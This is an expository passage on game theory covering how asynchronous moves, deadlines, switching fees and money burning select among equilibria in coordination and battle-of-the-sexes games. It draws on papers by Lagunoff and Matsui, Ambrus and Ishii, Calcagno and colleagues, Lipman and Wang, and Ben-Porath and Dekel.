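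In an example from *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games*, each player gets 2 if both play R, 1 if both play L, and nothing if their choices differ. If the players move simultaneously, every average payoff from 2/3 to 2 can arise in equilibrium. If they take turns and are patient, all equilibrium payoffs are close to 2.

The proof first shows that nobody leaves R once both players are on it. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period, and express payoffs as averages per period. Let v be the lowest average that any equilibrium gives the players when both are on R. The player whose turn it is can keep R. She then earns 2 now, both players are still on R, and the equilibrium gives them at least v from the next period on. Therefore

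v ≥ (1 − δ)2 + δv,

which simplifies to v ≥ 2. Since no outcome pays more than 2, v is exactly 2, however patient or impatient the players are.

This step needs identical interests because the other player moves next and will look after his own payoff, which protects her only if their payoffs are the same. Lagunoff and Matsui also explain the result in terms of threats. To stop her from keeping R, he would have to threaten to leave R himself, which would hurt him as much as her. He would carry out the threat only to avoid a still larger loss, which she could inflict only by suffering the same loss herself. Each loss must exceed the one before by at least a fixed amount, and payoffs are bounded, so this chain of threats cannot continue indefinitely.

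A player on L whose opponent is on R will switch to R, because she then earns 2 forever. If both are on L, the player whose turn it is can therefore switch first, knowing that the other will follow. She earns nothing for one period and 2 in every period after that, a discounted average of 2δ. No equilibrium can give her less, so every equilibrium payoff approaches 2 as δ approaches 1. If δ is below one half, however, switching first is worth less than the 1 she gets from staying on L, and both players can stay there forever.

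The result holds for any finite number of players and any timing in which no two of them can move at once, including independent random revision opportunities. The delay between moves can be very short. In another example from the 1995 paper, both players revise once per round, a moment apart and in random order. This is almost the standard repeated game, but the result still holds because whoever goes second sees what the other has done.

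### What if interests are only nearly identical?

The theorem seems to depend on the two players valuing every outcome in exactly the same way, which they rarely do. If we plot each pair of actions as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis, all the points lie on one line when the players' interests are identical. Almost any small change in the payoffs moves some points off that line.

Prajit Dutta proved a folk theorem in 1995 for stochastic games, in which today's actions affect which game the players face tomorrow. Games with alternating moves belong to this class because each player's action restricts what can happen when the other moves. Lagunoff and Matsui acknowledge that Dutta's theorem applies to their setting whenever the payoff points span an area instead of a line. Sufficiently patient players then have the same many equilibria as in the standard repeated game. In 2001,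 Yoon proved a folk theorem for games in which not everyone can move at the same time, requiring only that no player's payoffs be a rescaled version of another's.

The running example falls under these folk theorems. When the players' actions differ, the player on R gets 2 + B and the player on L gets nothing, so their interests are not identical. A player who punishes the other need not suffer equally, and later play can reward him for punishing. If he is patient enough, even a small reward per period adds up to sufficient compensation.

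Matsui and Lagunoff (2001), in *Are "Anti-Folk Theorems" in repeated games nongeneric?*, reply that the objection depends on the order of two limits. Folk theorems fix the payoffs and then make the players more and more patient. If we instead fix the discount factor close to 1, then in every game sufficiently close to the game with identical interests, all equilibrium payoffs are close to the best payoff.

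Both claims are correct. For any given conflict of interest, enough patience brings the other equilibria back, and for any given degree of patience, a small enough conflict keeps them out. The neighbourhood must therefore shrink to nothing as the discount factor approaches 1. The reply has some force in applications, because one can usually estimate lock-in periods and discount rates. The engineering firm's impatience ratio is 0.5, and it isn't obvious why results for a ratio of zero should apply to it.

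Extreme patience can thus make coordination harder. The 1997 paper has a theorem on this for games of common interest, where both players strictly prefer the same outcome to all others but may disagree about the rest. Suppose each player's payoffs are scaled so that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, and suppose no other outcome gives either player more than 0.3. When players take turns, the theorem's condition holds for discount factors between 0.3 and about 0.51, and both players always choose the best outcome. Much less patient players can get stuck in any strict equilibrium, while the folk theorem applies to much more patient players, provided their payoffs span an area.

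### How patient must a leader be?

Ambrus and Ishii calculate exactly how much patience is enough when two players face the usual timing friction. Payoffs accrue continuously, and each player sees what the other is doing. As in the running example, the two outcomes in which the players match are strict equilibria of the one-shot game, and both players prefer the same one.

Most of Ambrus and Ishii's results concern Markov perfect equilibria. These are subgame perfect equilibria in which choices depend only on what currently affects payoffs, which here is the other player's current action. This restriction rules out threats based on past behaviour. They defend it by citing work by V. Bhaskar and others, who found that natural refinements select Markov equilibria when players move at different times and have bounded memory.

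Let R be the action that both players would prefer to share, and let u(R,L) be the payoff of a player who is on R while her opponent is on L. All-R is the only long-run outcome if, in every Markov perfect equilibrium and from every starting point, play reaches it in finite time and stays there. Ambrus and Ishii prove that this is so exactly when two conditions hold. The leading condition is

[r·u(R,L) + k·u(R,R)]/(r + k) > u(L,L),

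and the staying condition is

u(R,R) + u(R,L)·k/(k + r) > u(L,R) + u(L,L)·k/(k + r).

Each has to hold for at least one of the players, not necessarily the same one.

The leading condition, which only one player needs to satisfy, compares the payoff from staying at all-L forever with the payoff from moving to R and waiting for the other player to follow. The leader gets u(R,L) until the other player's next opportunity to move and u(R,R) from then on.

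The staying condition concerns the fear of being left behind. Suppose both players are on R, and each expects the other to switch to L at the first opportunity and remain there. If both would rather leave first than be left, the fear is self-fulfilling and they lose the good outcome. The condition ensures that at least one of them would rather stay on R until the other has switched.

Ambrus and Ishii first prove that players cannot keep returning to mismatched actions in equilibrium, so play must be able to settle at all-R or all-L. They then show that the leading and staying conditions rule out every way all-L could persist. In one case, which the leading condition excludes, each player matches the other's current action, so both all-L and all-R persist. In the other cases, which the staying condition excludes, players abandon all-R for all-L, sometimes at random.

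The staying condition is the same as in a large population. A player who expects the other to go to L whatever she does cannot influence that choice, so she makes the same calculation that decided whether all-R was absorbing in Matsui and Matsuyama's test. With r/k = 0.5, the condition is B > −1 in both cases. Having few players matters because of the leading condition. One of two players can compare all-R with all-L because she can bring the other player along, whereas a member of a large population who moves to R changes only her own payoff.

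### The running example with two players

At B = 1.5, a player who leads from L to R earns 3.5 a year instead of 4 until the other follows, a loss of 0.5 a year. After that she earns 4.5, a permanent gain of 0.5 a year. The expected loss has a present value of 0.5/(r + k), and the expected gain has a present value k/r times as large, so leading is worthwhile if r is below k. Because the staying condition holds at every discount rate, all-R is the only long-run outcome if r is below k.

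For two engineering firms with k = 0.1 and r = 0.05, leading is worth an average of 4.17 a year, compared with 4 for staying on L. In a large population with the same payoffs and ratio of r to k, everyone could stay on L forever.

At B = 0, the preferred outcome is all-L, so R and L change places in the two conditions. A player who leads from R to L gives up 3 a year while she waits and gains 1 a year afterwards, so she leads only if r/k is below 1/3. If both players are on L and she expects the other to leave for R, staying earns her 4 a year instead of 2 until he goes, and then 0 instead of 3 until she can follow. She prefers to stay only if r/k is above 1/2. No discount rate meets both conditions, because a player patient enough to lead to L is also patient enough to leave it when she expects the other to leave. All-L is therefore never the only long-run outcome.

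| Payoff parameter B | Pareto-dominant | Risk-dominant | Pareto-dominant outcome is the only long-run outcome if r/k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | L | L | below 1 |
| −0.3 | L | R | between 0.17 and 0.48 |
| 0 | L | R | (no value) |
| 1.2 | R | R | below 0.25 |
| 1.5 | R | R | below 1 |

When players are very patient, the two conditions hold exactly when the Pareto-dominant action is also risk-dominant. At B = −0.3 the Pareto-dominant action is not risk-dominant, but moderately patient players still end up playing it.

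Ambrus and Ishii give an example in which L always pays zero, R pays 1 if both play it, and a player alone on R gets −(1 + ε), for a small positive ε. L is risk-dominant because R has a negative average payoff against an opponent who chooses by coin toss. With ε = 0.1, the only long-run outcome is still that both play R if r/k is between 0.1 and about 0.91. Above 0.91, neither player is willing to switch to R first. Below 0.1, both players can be so afraid of being left alone on R that they abandon it.

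Whether some discount rates work depends on how much confidence the preferred action requires. For each player, divide the temporary loss from leading by the gain when the other follows, and let q be the smaller of the two ratios. Ambrus and Ishii show that some range of discount rates works if and only if the action is 1/(1 + q)-dominant for at least one player, meaning that it requires a confidence of at most 1/(1 + q). At B = 0, a player who leads to L loses 3 and gains 4 when the other follows, so q is 0.75 and the limit is 0.57. L requires a confidence of 0.6, which is slightly above the limit, so no range of discount rates works.

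Unequal revision rates make leading easier. Suppose B is zero and one player revises twice as often as the other. The faster player has little reason to leave L early, since he could soon follow if the other left. The slower player is willing to lead from R to L because the faster one will soon join her. Ambrus and Ishii's conditions for unequal rates imply that all-L is the only long-run outcome whenever r is less than a third of the faster player's revision rate.

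### Who goes first?

Players may disagree about who should switch first even when the long-run outcome is certain. Ambrus and Ishii consider a game in which each player gets 3 if both play R and zero if both play L. If they differ, the player on R gets −2 and the player on L gets −1. When r/k is between 1 and 1.5, all-R is the only long-run outcome, but player 1 switches first from L to R in one equilibrium and player 2 does in another. In each, the other player waits on L until the first has moved, so the players' payoffs along the way depend on which equilibrium they play.

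If choices can depend on the whole history, uniqueness needs stronger conditions. Ambrus and Ishii give sufficient conditions for all subgame perfect equilibria to end at the preferred outcome. In the running example at B = 1.5, these conditions hold when r/k is between about 0.32 and 1. The result for Markov equilibria has no lower limit on r/k in this example. When players can make threats, the lower limit must stay above zero because folk theorems apply to very patient players.

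### More than two players

With several players, one leader may not be enough to make the next player follow. Ambrus and Ishii study groups of n identical players and restrict attention to symmetric Markov perfect equilibria, in which everyone uses the same rule. Let D(i) be the advantage of R over L for a player when i of the others are on R, and let all-R again be the outcome that everybody prefers. If the players are patient enough, all-R is the only long-run outcome when

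D(0) + D(1) + … + D(n − 1) > 0.

The sum gives equal weight to every possible number of others on R. Suppose three patient players are on R, and one of them expects the other two to switch to L as soon as they can. Before her next chance to switch, she expects to spend 1/(3k) with both others on R. With probability 2/3, at least one of them revises before she does, and she then expects to spend 1/(2k) with one other on R, which contributes 2/3 × 1/(2k) = 1/(3k). With probability 1/3, both revise before she does, and she then expects to spend 1/k as the only player on R, which also contributes 1/(3k). If the sum is positive, she stays on R despite her pessimism.

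If R yields v when all three play it and 0 otherwise, while L always yields 1, the sum is v − 3. Patient players therefore end up on R if v exceeds 3, the same threshold as in the large population that met in groups of three. With ten players, v must exceed 10. A player who expected each of the other nine to choose by tossing a coin would prefer R only if v exceeded 512.

Ambrus and Ishii also show that patient players' payoffs are close to the all-R payoff from every starting point, so they lose little while play moves to R. If the sum is negative, patient players have an equilibrium in which everyone always picks L. But they also have one, possibly with random choices, in which all-R persists once reached. Asynchronous moves can thus single out the outcome that everybody prefers, but never the inferior one.

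These results hold for a group of a given size once its members are patient enough. Iijima and Oyama's example instead fixes r/k and lets the group grow, and multiple equilibria survive in arbitrarily large finite populations. A few very patient players can lead one another to a better outcome, but this gives little reason to expect thousands of firms with ordinary discount rates to do the same.

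### Revising before a deadline

In the models so far, play never ends, so a player can always worry about what the other will do later. A known final date changes this. *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2014) studies players who prepare their actions before a deadline. Each player can revise at independent random times, everybody sees the current plans, and only the actions in place at the deadline count. Revisions are free. A fee for each change would alter the players' incentives.

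Stock exchanges such as Nasdaq and Euronext have a similar arrangement. For half an hour before trading begins, participants can enter, change and withdraw orders that everyone can see, and only the orders still posted at the opening are binding. Experimenters have also simulated this arrangement in the laboratory.

Calcagno and colleagues prove that two players with a common interest in one outcome will almost certainly reach it in every subgame perfect equilibrium if the time before the deadline is long enough. The outcome doesn't have to be risk-dominant. In the running example at B = 0, the players end up on L, although no discount rate could guarantee this in the infinite game.

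The proof works backwards from the deadline. Suppose both players are on L and very little time remains. Neither will leave, because she might not get another opportunity and would then end with less than 4. Slightly earlier, each player knows that if she stays on L, neither will leave later, so she stays too. Calcagno and colleagues extend this argument to show that a player picks L whenever the other is on L, however much time remains. In the infinite game at B = 0, each player could leave L because she expected the other to leave, but with a deadline she has no reason to expect that.

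A player who starts on R can now lead without much risk. She switches to L at her first opportunity and stays there, and the other player joins her at his next one. If each expects ten opportunities before the deadline, the chance that they don't complete both switches in time is about one in 2,000. Every equilibrium therefore gives her at least 3.998.

Dutta (2012), in *Coordination need not be a problem*, proves that when players move asynchronously over a finite horizon, every subgame perfect equilibrium again leads to the outcome they all prefer. His players move in a fixed order, unlike those in Calcagno and colleagues' model.

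Ten rounds of the running example show how an end date helps even when players earn payoffs in every round. Let B be 0.1, to avoid a tie, and suppose that the players take turns, start on R and do not discount. Compared with both staying on R, a player who leads to L loses 3.1 in that round and gains 0.9 in each later one, so she prefers to lead if at least four more rounds follow. She would rather the other led, because the player still on R then earns 2.1 while the leader earns nothing. Working backwards from the last round shows that the first player to move waits, the second leads in round two, and both are on L from round three. With simultaneous moves, more than a thousand paths were possible.

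### How many moves can players make together?

Calcagno and colleagues also allow some revision opportunities to reach both players at once, though the players don't know which ones are shared. They show that if nearly all opportunities are shared, every strict equilibrium of the one-shot game can still be the outcome.

For the running example, the inequality in their proof gives the exact share of simultaneous opportunities above which the result fails. At B = 0, consider an equilibrium in which both players pick R at every opportunity. Suppose she gets an opportunity just before the deadline while he is on L. If he shares the opportunity, he will switch to R, and she gains 3 by picking R. If the opportunity is hers alone, he will probably remain on L, and she loses 2 by picking R. She therefore picks R if more than 40 per cent of her opportunities are shared, and all-R is then an equilibrium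 despite the deadline. To pick R in the one-shot game, a player needs the same 40 per cent confidence that the other will pick R.

With more than two players, a deadline may not be enough even if no two players move at once. Calcagno and colleagues give an example with three players who revise at the same rate. If all three play R, each gets 1. If exactly two play R, everybody gets −1. If only one does, she gets −1 and the two on L get zero. Suppose two are on R shortly before the deadline. If the player on L joined them, all three would get the best outcome. But either R player may fear that the other will switch first and leave her alone on R, so she moves to L and secures zero. A group that starts with one player on R can therefore remain there until the deadline.

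This cannot happen if the players' interests are similar enough. For each outcome, Calcagno and colleagues measure how far a player falls short of her best payoff, as a fraction of the most she could fall short. No player's fraction may be more than K times another's. If all n players revise equally often and K is below (n − 1)/(n − 2), the preferred outcome is almost certain given enough time. This limit is 2 for three players but 1.125 for ten, so larger groups need more closely aligned interests. The three-player example has a K of exactly 2, so it does not meet the condition.

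### When players want different outcomes

In the battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. Moving at different times can determine whose preferred action they both choose.

Ambrus and Ishii (2011), in *Asynchronous Choice in Battle of the Sexes Games*, analyse an infinite version with this example:

| | Player 2 on R | Player 2 on L |
|---|---|---|
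| Player 1 on R | 4 for player 1, 2 for player 2 | 1 for player 1, −4 for player 2 |
| Player 1 on L | −2 for player 1, 3 for player 2 | 2 for player 1, 4 for player 2 |

Player 1 prefers all-R and player 2 prefers all-L. If each insists on their own favourite, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −4, so player 2 loses far more from a standoff. When r equals k, player 2 averages 0 by holding out on L until player 1 gives in, but 2 by going along with R. Player 1 can expect an average of 2.5 by insisting on R, compared with 2 at all-L. Every subgame perfect equilibrium therefore ends at all-R.

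Their conditions for Markov equilibria imply that all-R is the only long-run outcome in this game when r/k is between 1/3 and 2. Above 2, player 1 is too impatient to hold out for R, so all-L can persist as well. Below 1/3, player 2 is also patient enough to hold out for L, and neither player can force the other to give in. A battle of the sexes without a deadline can therefore have a unique long-run outcome only when patience is intermediate.

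With a deadline, Calcagno and colleagues find a unique equilibrium for almost all payoffs and revision rates, and given enough time, play nearly always ends at one player's favourite outcome. Close to the deadline, a player whose action differs from the other's switches at the first opportunity, because ending on different actions would be worse. Earlier, she may prefer to hold out, hoping the other gives in. The player willing to hold out closer to the deadline wins, because the other foresees this and gives in well before then.

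In one example, all-R gives both players a payoff of 3, while all-L gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 6. If each insists on their own favourite, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 1. If both can revise once a day on average, player 1 can hold out until about 8 hours before the deadline, but player 2 only until about 10 hours before it, so they end up on R. This happens even though player 2 would gain 3 from all-L and player 1 would lose only 2, because the result depends on how each player's payoff in a standoff compares with their payoffs at the two equilibria.

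If the payoffs are symmetric, the player who can revise less often gets the equilibrium she prefers. Her opponent knows that she may have no further chance to give in before the deadline, so he has more reason to give in himself.

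## What does a fixed cost of switching do?

Players who move at different times can lead one another because each finds the other's action fixed when she chooses. A switching fee can have a similar effect even when players move simultaneously, because a player may keep her action to avoid the fee. Lipman and Wang study this in a two-player game of known length, divided into short periods. Both players can change actions at the start of every period. Their first choices are free, and each later change costs a fee c. Payoffs accrue per unit of time without discounting, so a period half as long pays half as much.

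Shorter periods leave the total at stake unchanged but make each period's gain smaller relative to the fee. Only the ratio of period length to fee matters. Multiplying the fee, the period length and the whole span by ten also multiplies every total by ten, so no player has a reason to behave differently. The length of the span has no separate effect unless it is very short, because the argument works backwards from the end.

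### The last moments

Let B be 1.5 and c be 0.9. Each player earns 4.5 when both are on R and 4 when both are on L. If their actions differ, the player on R earns 3.5 and the player on L earns nothing.

Theorists usually solve a game with a known end by backward induction, working out the last period first and then each earlier one. Without a fee, the players must be at one of the two one-shot equilibria in the last period, since a mismatched player would switch. With a fee and short periods, this no longer holds. If the last period lasts 0.03 units, an L player facing R would gain 4.5 × 0.03 = 0.135 by switching to R, much less than the fee, so both players keep their current actions even if they differ.

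Slightly earlier, only one of the two mismatched players is willing to pay the fee. If the opponent's action stays fixed, the L player gains 4.5 per unit of time by switching to R, so he recovers the fee if more than 0.2 units remain. The R player gains only 0.5 per unit by switching to L, so she recovers it only if more than 1.8 units remain.

| Time remaining | L player facing R | R player facing L |
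|---|---|---|
| less than 0.2 | stays on L | stays on R |
| 0.2 to 1.8 | joins R | stays on R |
| more than 1.8 | joins R | would leave if her opponent were never going to move |

### How the commitment carries back

Suppose each period lasts 0.03 units and a little more than 1.8 units remain. The R player could now recover the fee for switching to L if her opponent were going to stay there. But she knows that by the next period switching will no longer be worth the fee, so he will join her on R. If she stays on R for one more period, she loses at most 0.015, the difference between 4 and 3.5 over that period. The fee is 0.9, so she stays. Her opponent would have to pay the fee in the next period anyway, so he pays it now to avoid another period with no payoff. The same reasoning applies one period earlier, and so on back to the start.

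A player who begins on R therefore knows that her opponent will also be on R within one period. If the whole span is 3 units, she earns at least 13.47. If she begins on L, she earns less than 12.6, even if her opponent also begins on L and they both move to R one period later. Both players therefore begin on R, and the switching fee keeps them there, so neither ever pays it.

The periods need not be very short. In this example, the argument works for any period shorter than 1.8 units, provided there are at least three periods. Suppose there are ten periods of one unit each. With a fee of 0.6, the only equilibrium path has both players on R in all ten periods. With a fee of 0.4, a player would pay to match an opponent on L even for a single period, and playing L in all ten periods is an equilibrium again. The dividing line is a fee of 0.5, which equals the player's gain from matching the opponent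 for one period.

The fee can also be too large to select one equilibrium. If the span of play is so short that switching is never worth the fee, the first choice is final, and the players face the one-shot game with its two equilibria.

### What the theorem covers

Lipman and Wang consider symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria, one of which both players prefer. They prove that if the Pareto-dominant action is also risk-dominant, then for almost every sufficiently small fee, and for every period shorter than some fixed multiple of that fee, the only subgame perfect equilibrium outcome is that both players take this action in every period. "Almost every" excludes ties. In the example, periods of 0.02 units would create a tie, because the L player would be indifferent at the decision made with exactly 0.2 units remaining.

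In the running example, the theorem selects R when B is between 1 and 2, and L when B is between −3 and −0.5. When B is between −0.5 and 1, the two criteria conflict, and Lipman and Wang show that one equilibrium has both players always playing R and another has both always playing L. They do not describe what other equilibria may exist.

At B = 0, for instance, an L player facing R switches to R while more than 0.3 units of time remain, and an R player facing L switches to L only while more than 0.45 remain. If the players are mismatched when between 0.3 and 0.45 units remain, the L player therefore switches and the R player stays. Either player could use this to pull the other to R, but neither wants to, because they earn 4 each on L and only 3 each on R. Both begin on L if each expects the other to do so. They both begin on R if that is what each expects of the other, because a player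 who began on L would soon have to incur the switching cost to join the other on R.

A large population with changing payoffs and short lock-in periods would go to R throughout this range. The fee does not select R, because commitment only works if a player wants the outcome she can commit to.

Players can sometimes do better by giving up actions altogether. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) studies games in which players can publicly rule out some of their own future actions before choosing among the rest. The efficient outcome is then the only equilibrium outcome in pure coordination games and in the stag hunt, where the better outcome requires more trust, even though players still move simultaneously.

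### When a high fee is an advantage

In the battle of the sexes, the switching fee almost always leaves only one outcome. Lipman and Wang consider a standoff where each player insists on their own favourite, and they call what a player would gain by giving in the "incentive to blink". For almost every small fee and for short enough periods, the player with the smaller incentive gets their favourite outcome from the first period on.

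In the game from Ambrus and Ishii, player 1 prefers all-R and player 2 prefers all-L. Giving in would raise player 1's payoff from 1 to 2 and player 2's from −4 to 2, gains of 1 and 6. With a switching fee of 0.9, player 1 gives in only if more than 0.9 units of time remain, while player 2 gives in if more than 0.15 remain. When between 0.15 and 0.9 units remain, only player 2 would give in. By the same backward reasoning as before, this lets player 1 keep playing R from the start.

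If the players' fees differ, we have to divide each player's incentive by that player's fee. Player 2 would get all-L if his fee were more than six times player 1's, because a higher fee makes a player less willing to switch.

The fee favours one of the outcomes late in the game. If the players disagree about which outcome they prefer, one of them wants the favoured outcome and will exploit the advantage, but if they agree, the fee may favour an outcome that neither wants. Lipman and Wang point out that disagreement therefore makes it easier to obtain a single prediction.

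They also give a condition that works with any number of actions. A pair of actions is "defendable" by a player if it is her unique favourite outcome and any departure by her opponent lowers his payoff by at least as much as hers. With a small fee and short enough periods, a defendable pair is the only equilibrium outcome. In one example, the players earn 5 and 3 at player 1's favourite equilibrium, and 4 and 10 at player 2's. The players choose player 1's favourite in every period, although player 2's would give him 7 more and her only 1 less. Player 2 cannot defend his favourite, because if player 1 abandoned it, her payoff would fall by 1 and his by 10.

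*A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) lets switching fees determine which player can commit first, whereas most models of commitment assume that one player can. Players announce the actions they will take at a final date and can change their minds as often as they like, but each change incurs a fee that rises as the date approaches. With two players and two actions, there is again a unique subgame perfect equilibrium.

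### Fees that add equilibria or support threats

A small fee adds equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the game has a known end and switching is free, the players always defect.

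With a small fee and short periods, cooperating throughout is also an equilibrium. A player gains 1 per unit of time by cheating on a cooperator, and the victim gains 2 by defecting in return. Whenever enough time remains to make cheating worthwhile, punishing is worthwhile too, so the threat to punish is credible. If a player gained more by cheating than by punishing, mutual defection would be the only outcome.

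A fee can even make a threat to switch twice credible. In another of Lipman and Wang's games, the players would earn 5 and 2 without a fee. Player 2 can threaten to move to an action that leaves both with nothing, wait until player 1 changes her action, and then move back, after which they earn 3 and 10. He would pay two fees but gain 8 per unit of time. Player 1 therefore chooses the action he wants from the start, and he never has to carry out the threat.

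### What if the game has no end?

These results depend on the game ending, because only then is there a time when too little of it remains for a player to recover the switching fee. In *Switching costs in infinitely repeated games*, Lipman and Wang (2009) study games with discounted payoffs as both the fee and the length of a period become very small. If the fee becomes negligible compared with one period's payoff, the usual folk theorem holds. If it becomes large compared with one period's payoff but stays small compared with the payoff from the whole game, more outcomes are possible than under the folk theorem.

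At B = 1.5 without a fee, a player can secure an average of 3.6 by choosing R with probability 0.8 in every period. With a relatively large fee, the most she can secure is 3.5, which she gets by staying on R while her opponent plays L. Randomising would require frequent switching, and the fees would exceed the extra 0.1. An equilibrium can also require the players to waste payoffs by switching back and forth, under threat of punishment. In the limit, each player's average can be anything from 3.5 to 4.5, independently of the other's. If the game has a known end, the only equilibrium gives both players 4.5.

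Lipman and Wang show that a fee above twice the largest gain a player could plausibly make in one period is enough to make every average payoff that the original game can produce possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least this lower secure amount.

At B = 1.5, free switching allows many equilibria. The earlier theorem shows that an arbitrarily small fee can leave only one, provided that periods are short relative to the fee. If the periods keep their length and the fee shrinks, the many equilibria return before the fee reaches zero, so predictions do not jump as soon as the fee rises above zero.

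If the periods shrink faster than the fee, the game does not approach one with free switching. Suppose the game lasts 3 units of time, the fee is 0.001 and each period lasts 0.0001. A player who switched in every period would pay about 30 in fees, more than twice what she could earn. Lipman and Wang conclude that there is no discontinuity in the fee.

The set of equilibrium payoffs is discontinuous in the limit as periods shrink to zero length. If the fee stays fixed while the periods get shorter, the payoff from any given sequence of actions approaches its payoff in an infinitely repeated game in which players care about their long-run average and pay every fee in full. For a small fee, that infinite game has equilibrium averages from about 3.5 to 4.5, but the only equilibrium average in each of the finite games approaching it is 4.5. A model with infinitely many periods is therefore a poor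 approximation to one with very many short periods and a known end.

These results also affect which costs an economist can safely ignore. Lipman and Wang note that the cost of changing a price may be trivial compared with a firm's value but large compared with a day's profit. A firm that could reprice every day would then behave differently from one in a model without such costs.

### More rounds of the same length

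In *Folk theorems in repeated games with switching costs*, Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2024) keep the length of a round fixed and add more rounds. They average switching fees over time along with the other payoffs, so a fee stays the same size relative to one round's payoffs. The fee can depend on the player and on which actions they switch between.

In this setting, they prove folk theorems for infinitely repeated games in which players care about their long-run average payoff, and for discounted games with very patient players. The discounted result usually requires the players' possible payoffs to span an area rather than a line, but this condition holds automatically if every player faces some switching costs. Even when players have identical interests, their payoffs no longer always move together because each player pays a separate fee.

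If switching costs the same in both directions, a one-shot game is enough to find all the average payoffs that the repeated game can produce. In the one-shot game, each player picks a pair of actions, earns the average payoff from the two, and pays the switching cost if the two actions differ.

For games with a known end, the folk theorem also requires, roughly, that each player have a better and a worse equilibrium with which the game can finish, so that the others can reward or punish her. If the fee is small, two strict equilibria are enough, provided every player does better in one than in the other. The running example at B = 1.5 has two such equilibria, since all-R gives each player 4.5 and all-L gives 4.

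This is consistent with Lipman and Wang's theorem, which leaves only all-R at the same value of B, because the two results concern different ratios of the fee to the length of a round. With rounds lasting one unit and a fee below 0.5, all-L can serve as a punishment even in the last round, so adding rounds restores the many outcomes of the folk theorem. With a fee of 0.6, a player already on R would not pay to join an opponent on L for one round, so the threat to finish on L fails, and adding rounds does not restore it.

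Tsodikovich and colleagues also ask whether a player can benefit from facing a higher switching fee. When their folk theorems apply, a higher fee cannot raise the player's best equilibrium payoff, except by a margin that vanishes as the players become more patient or the game gets longer. In other cases it can help. In one example, only player 1 pays to switch, and one of her actions always earns her 1 more than the other. If switching is free, she takes the better action and both players earn 3 per round. In a three-round game with a fee of 2, she starts with the other action. Player 2 knows that she will not pay to switch, so he adjusts his own choice, and she earns 5 per round.

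### Paying to switch as a signal

In the cases so far, a fee influences the other player because whoever has chosen an action will not want to pay to leave it. Paying a fee may also reveal what a player expects. Suppose two players are on L at B = 1.5, and one pays 0.9 to move to R. She loses 0.5 per unit of time while she is alone there and gains 0.5 per unit once the other joins her, so she can come out ahead only if they spend more than 1.8 units together on R. If her opponent thinks she is sensible, he can infer that she expects him to follow.

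Game theorists call this kind of inference forward induction. A player interprets a past move as part of a sensible plan and uses it to predict the rest of the plan. In backward induction, by contrast, a player considers only what is best from now on.

*Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) studies forward induction in games where a player can publicly destroy some of her own payoff (often called "burning money") before a single round of play. The argument applies to the running example at B = 0, where both players prefer all-L but R is risk-dominant. Suppose player 1 can burn 0.9 and player 2 can burn nothing.

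If player 1 burned the money and then played R, she would get at most 2.1. She can secure 2.4 without burning it, by playing R with probability 0.8. So if player 2 sees her burn the money, he should expect her to play L, and he should play L too. Burning would therefore give her 4 − 0.9 = 3.1.

Now suppose she does not burn the money. If she then played R, she would get at most 3, less than the 3.1 she could have had by burning it. Player 2 should therefore expect L again and play it. Player 1 gets 4 because she had the option to burn the money, even though she didn't use it.

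Ben-Porath and Dekel consider any finite game in which player 1 has a unique favourite outcome and player 2's action there is his only best reply to hers. They prove that if player 1 can burn any multiple of a small enough amount, repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies leaves only her favourite outcome, and she burns nothing. A strategy is weakly dominated if it is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Eric van Damme independently gave a similar example.

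Player 1 may need more than one possible sacrifice to signal that she is aiming for the better equilibrium. In one game, the players get 90 each at the better equilibrium, 72 each at the worse one, and nothing if they fail to match. Player 1 can guarantee herself 40. To show that she is not aiming for 72, she would have to burn at least 32, which would leave her with at most 58. Since 72 is more than 58, player 2 can't rule out that she is aiming for 72 if she doesn't burn anything.

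Two options, burning 33 or burning 16, are enough. Burning 33 is convincing because the worse equilibrium would then leave her with only 39, so burning 33 guarantees her 57. Burning 16 is then convincing too, because the worse equilibrium would leave her with 56, which is less than 57. Burning 16 therefore guarantees her 74. If she burns nothing, she must be aiming for 90, because the worse equilibrium would give her 72, which is less than 74.

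### Objections to the signal

The most serious difficulty arises when both players can burn money. Ben-Porath and Dekel consider a game that pays 9 each for cooperating and 6 each for playing safe. A player who plays safe against a cooperator gets 7, and the cooperator gets nothing. Before they choose, the players simultaneously decide whether to burn 1.5. The elimination then removes only the plan of burning the money and playing safe whatever the other has done. Each player may believe that both will cooperate only if she alone burns money, so both may burn it and play safe.

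If the players burn money in turn, the last to do so has the advantage. In the battle of the sexes, the second player can get his favourite outcome however much the first burns, so both want to be second, and the argument does not determine who will be. Even when several players all prefer the same outcome, Ben-Porath and Dekel derive that outcome only for a special arrangement in which the players signal one after another and each sees only the signals sent before hers.

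An answering signal can also undo a sacrifice built into the game, such as giving up a sure payoff. Suppose player 1 can take a sure 2 or play a battle of the sexes in which her favourite outcome pays her 5 and the other pays her 1. If she gives up the 2, player 2 can infer that she is aiming for 5. But if he can then burn 2 of his own payoff, the same elimination procedure predicts that she will take the sure 2. Ben-Porath and Dekel contrast this with signals about facts the sender cannot change, such as a worker's ability. An employer gains nothing by objecting to such a fact, but a player who dislikes another's plan may be able to change it.

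The inference is also difficult for the players. In the example at B = 0, player 2 has to realise that player 1 predicted how he would have interpreted a sacrifice she never made. The title of *How burning money requires a lot of rationality to be effective* refers to this kind of difficulty. Ben-Porath and Dekel cite Ariel Rubinstein's observation that people do not regard burning money as relevant to the game they are about to play.

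A switching fee is less open to Rubinstein's objection, because the player pays it to do something that matters to her opponent. But he can still refuse to follow. Suppose both players are on L in the battle of the sexes from Ambrus and Ishii, and player 1 pays to move to R. Player 2 may conclude that she expects him to follow, but he may also hope that she will return if he stays, so he cannot infer from her expectation which of them will give in. If the game has a known end and short periods, Lipman and Wang's argument implies that player 2 follows whatever he thinks her payment meant, because he loses more from a standoff.

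## What happens when players only react to past play?

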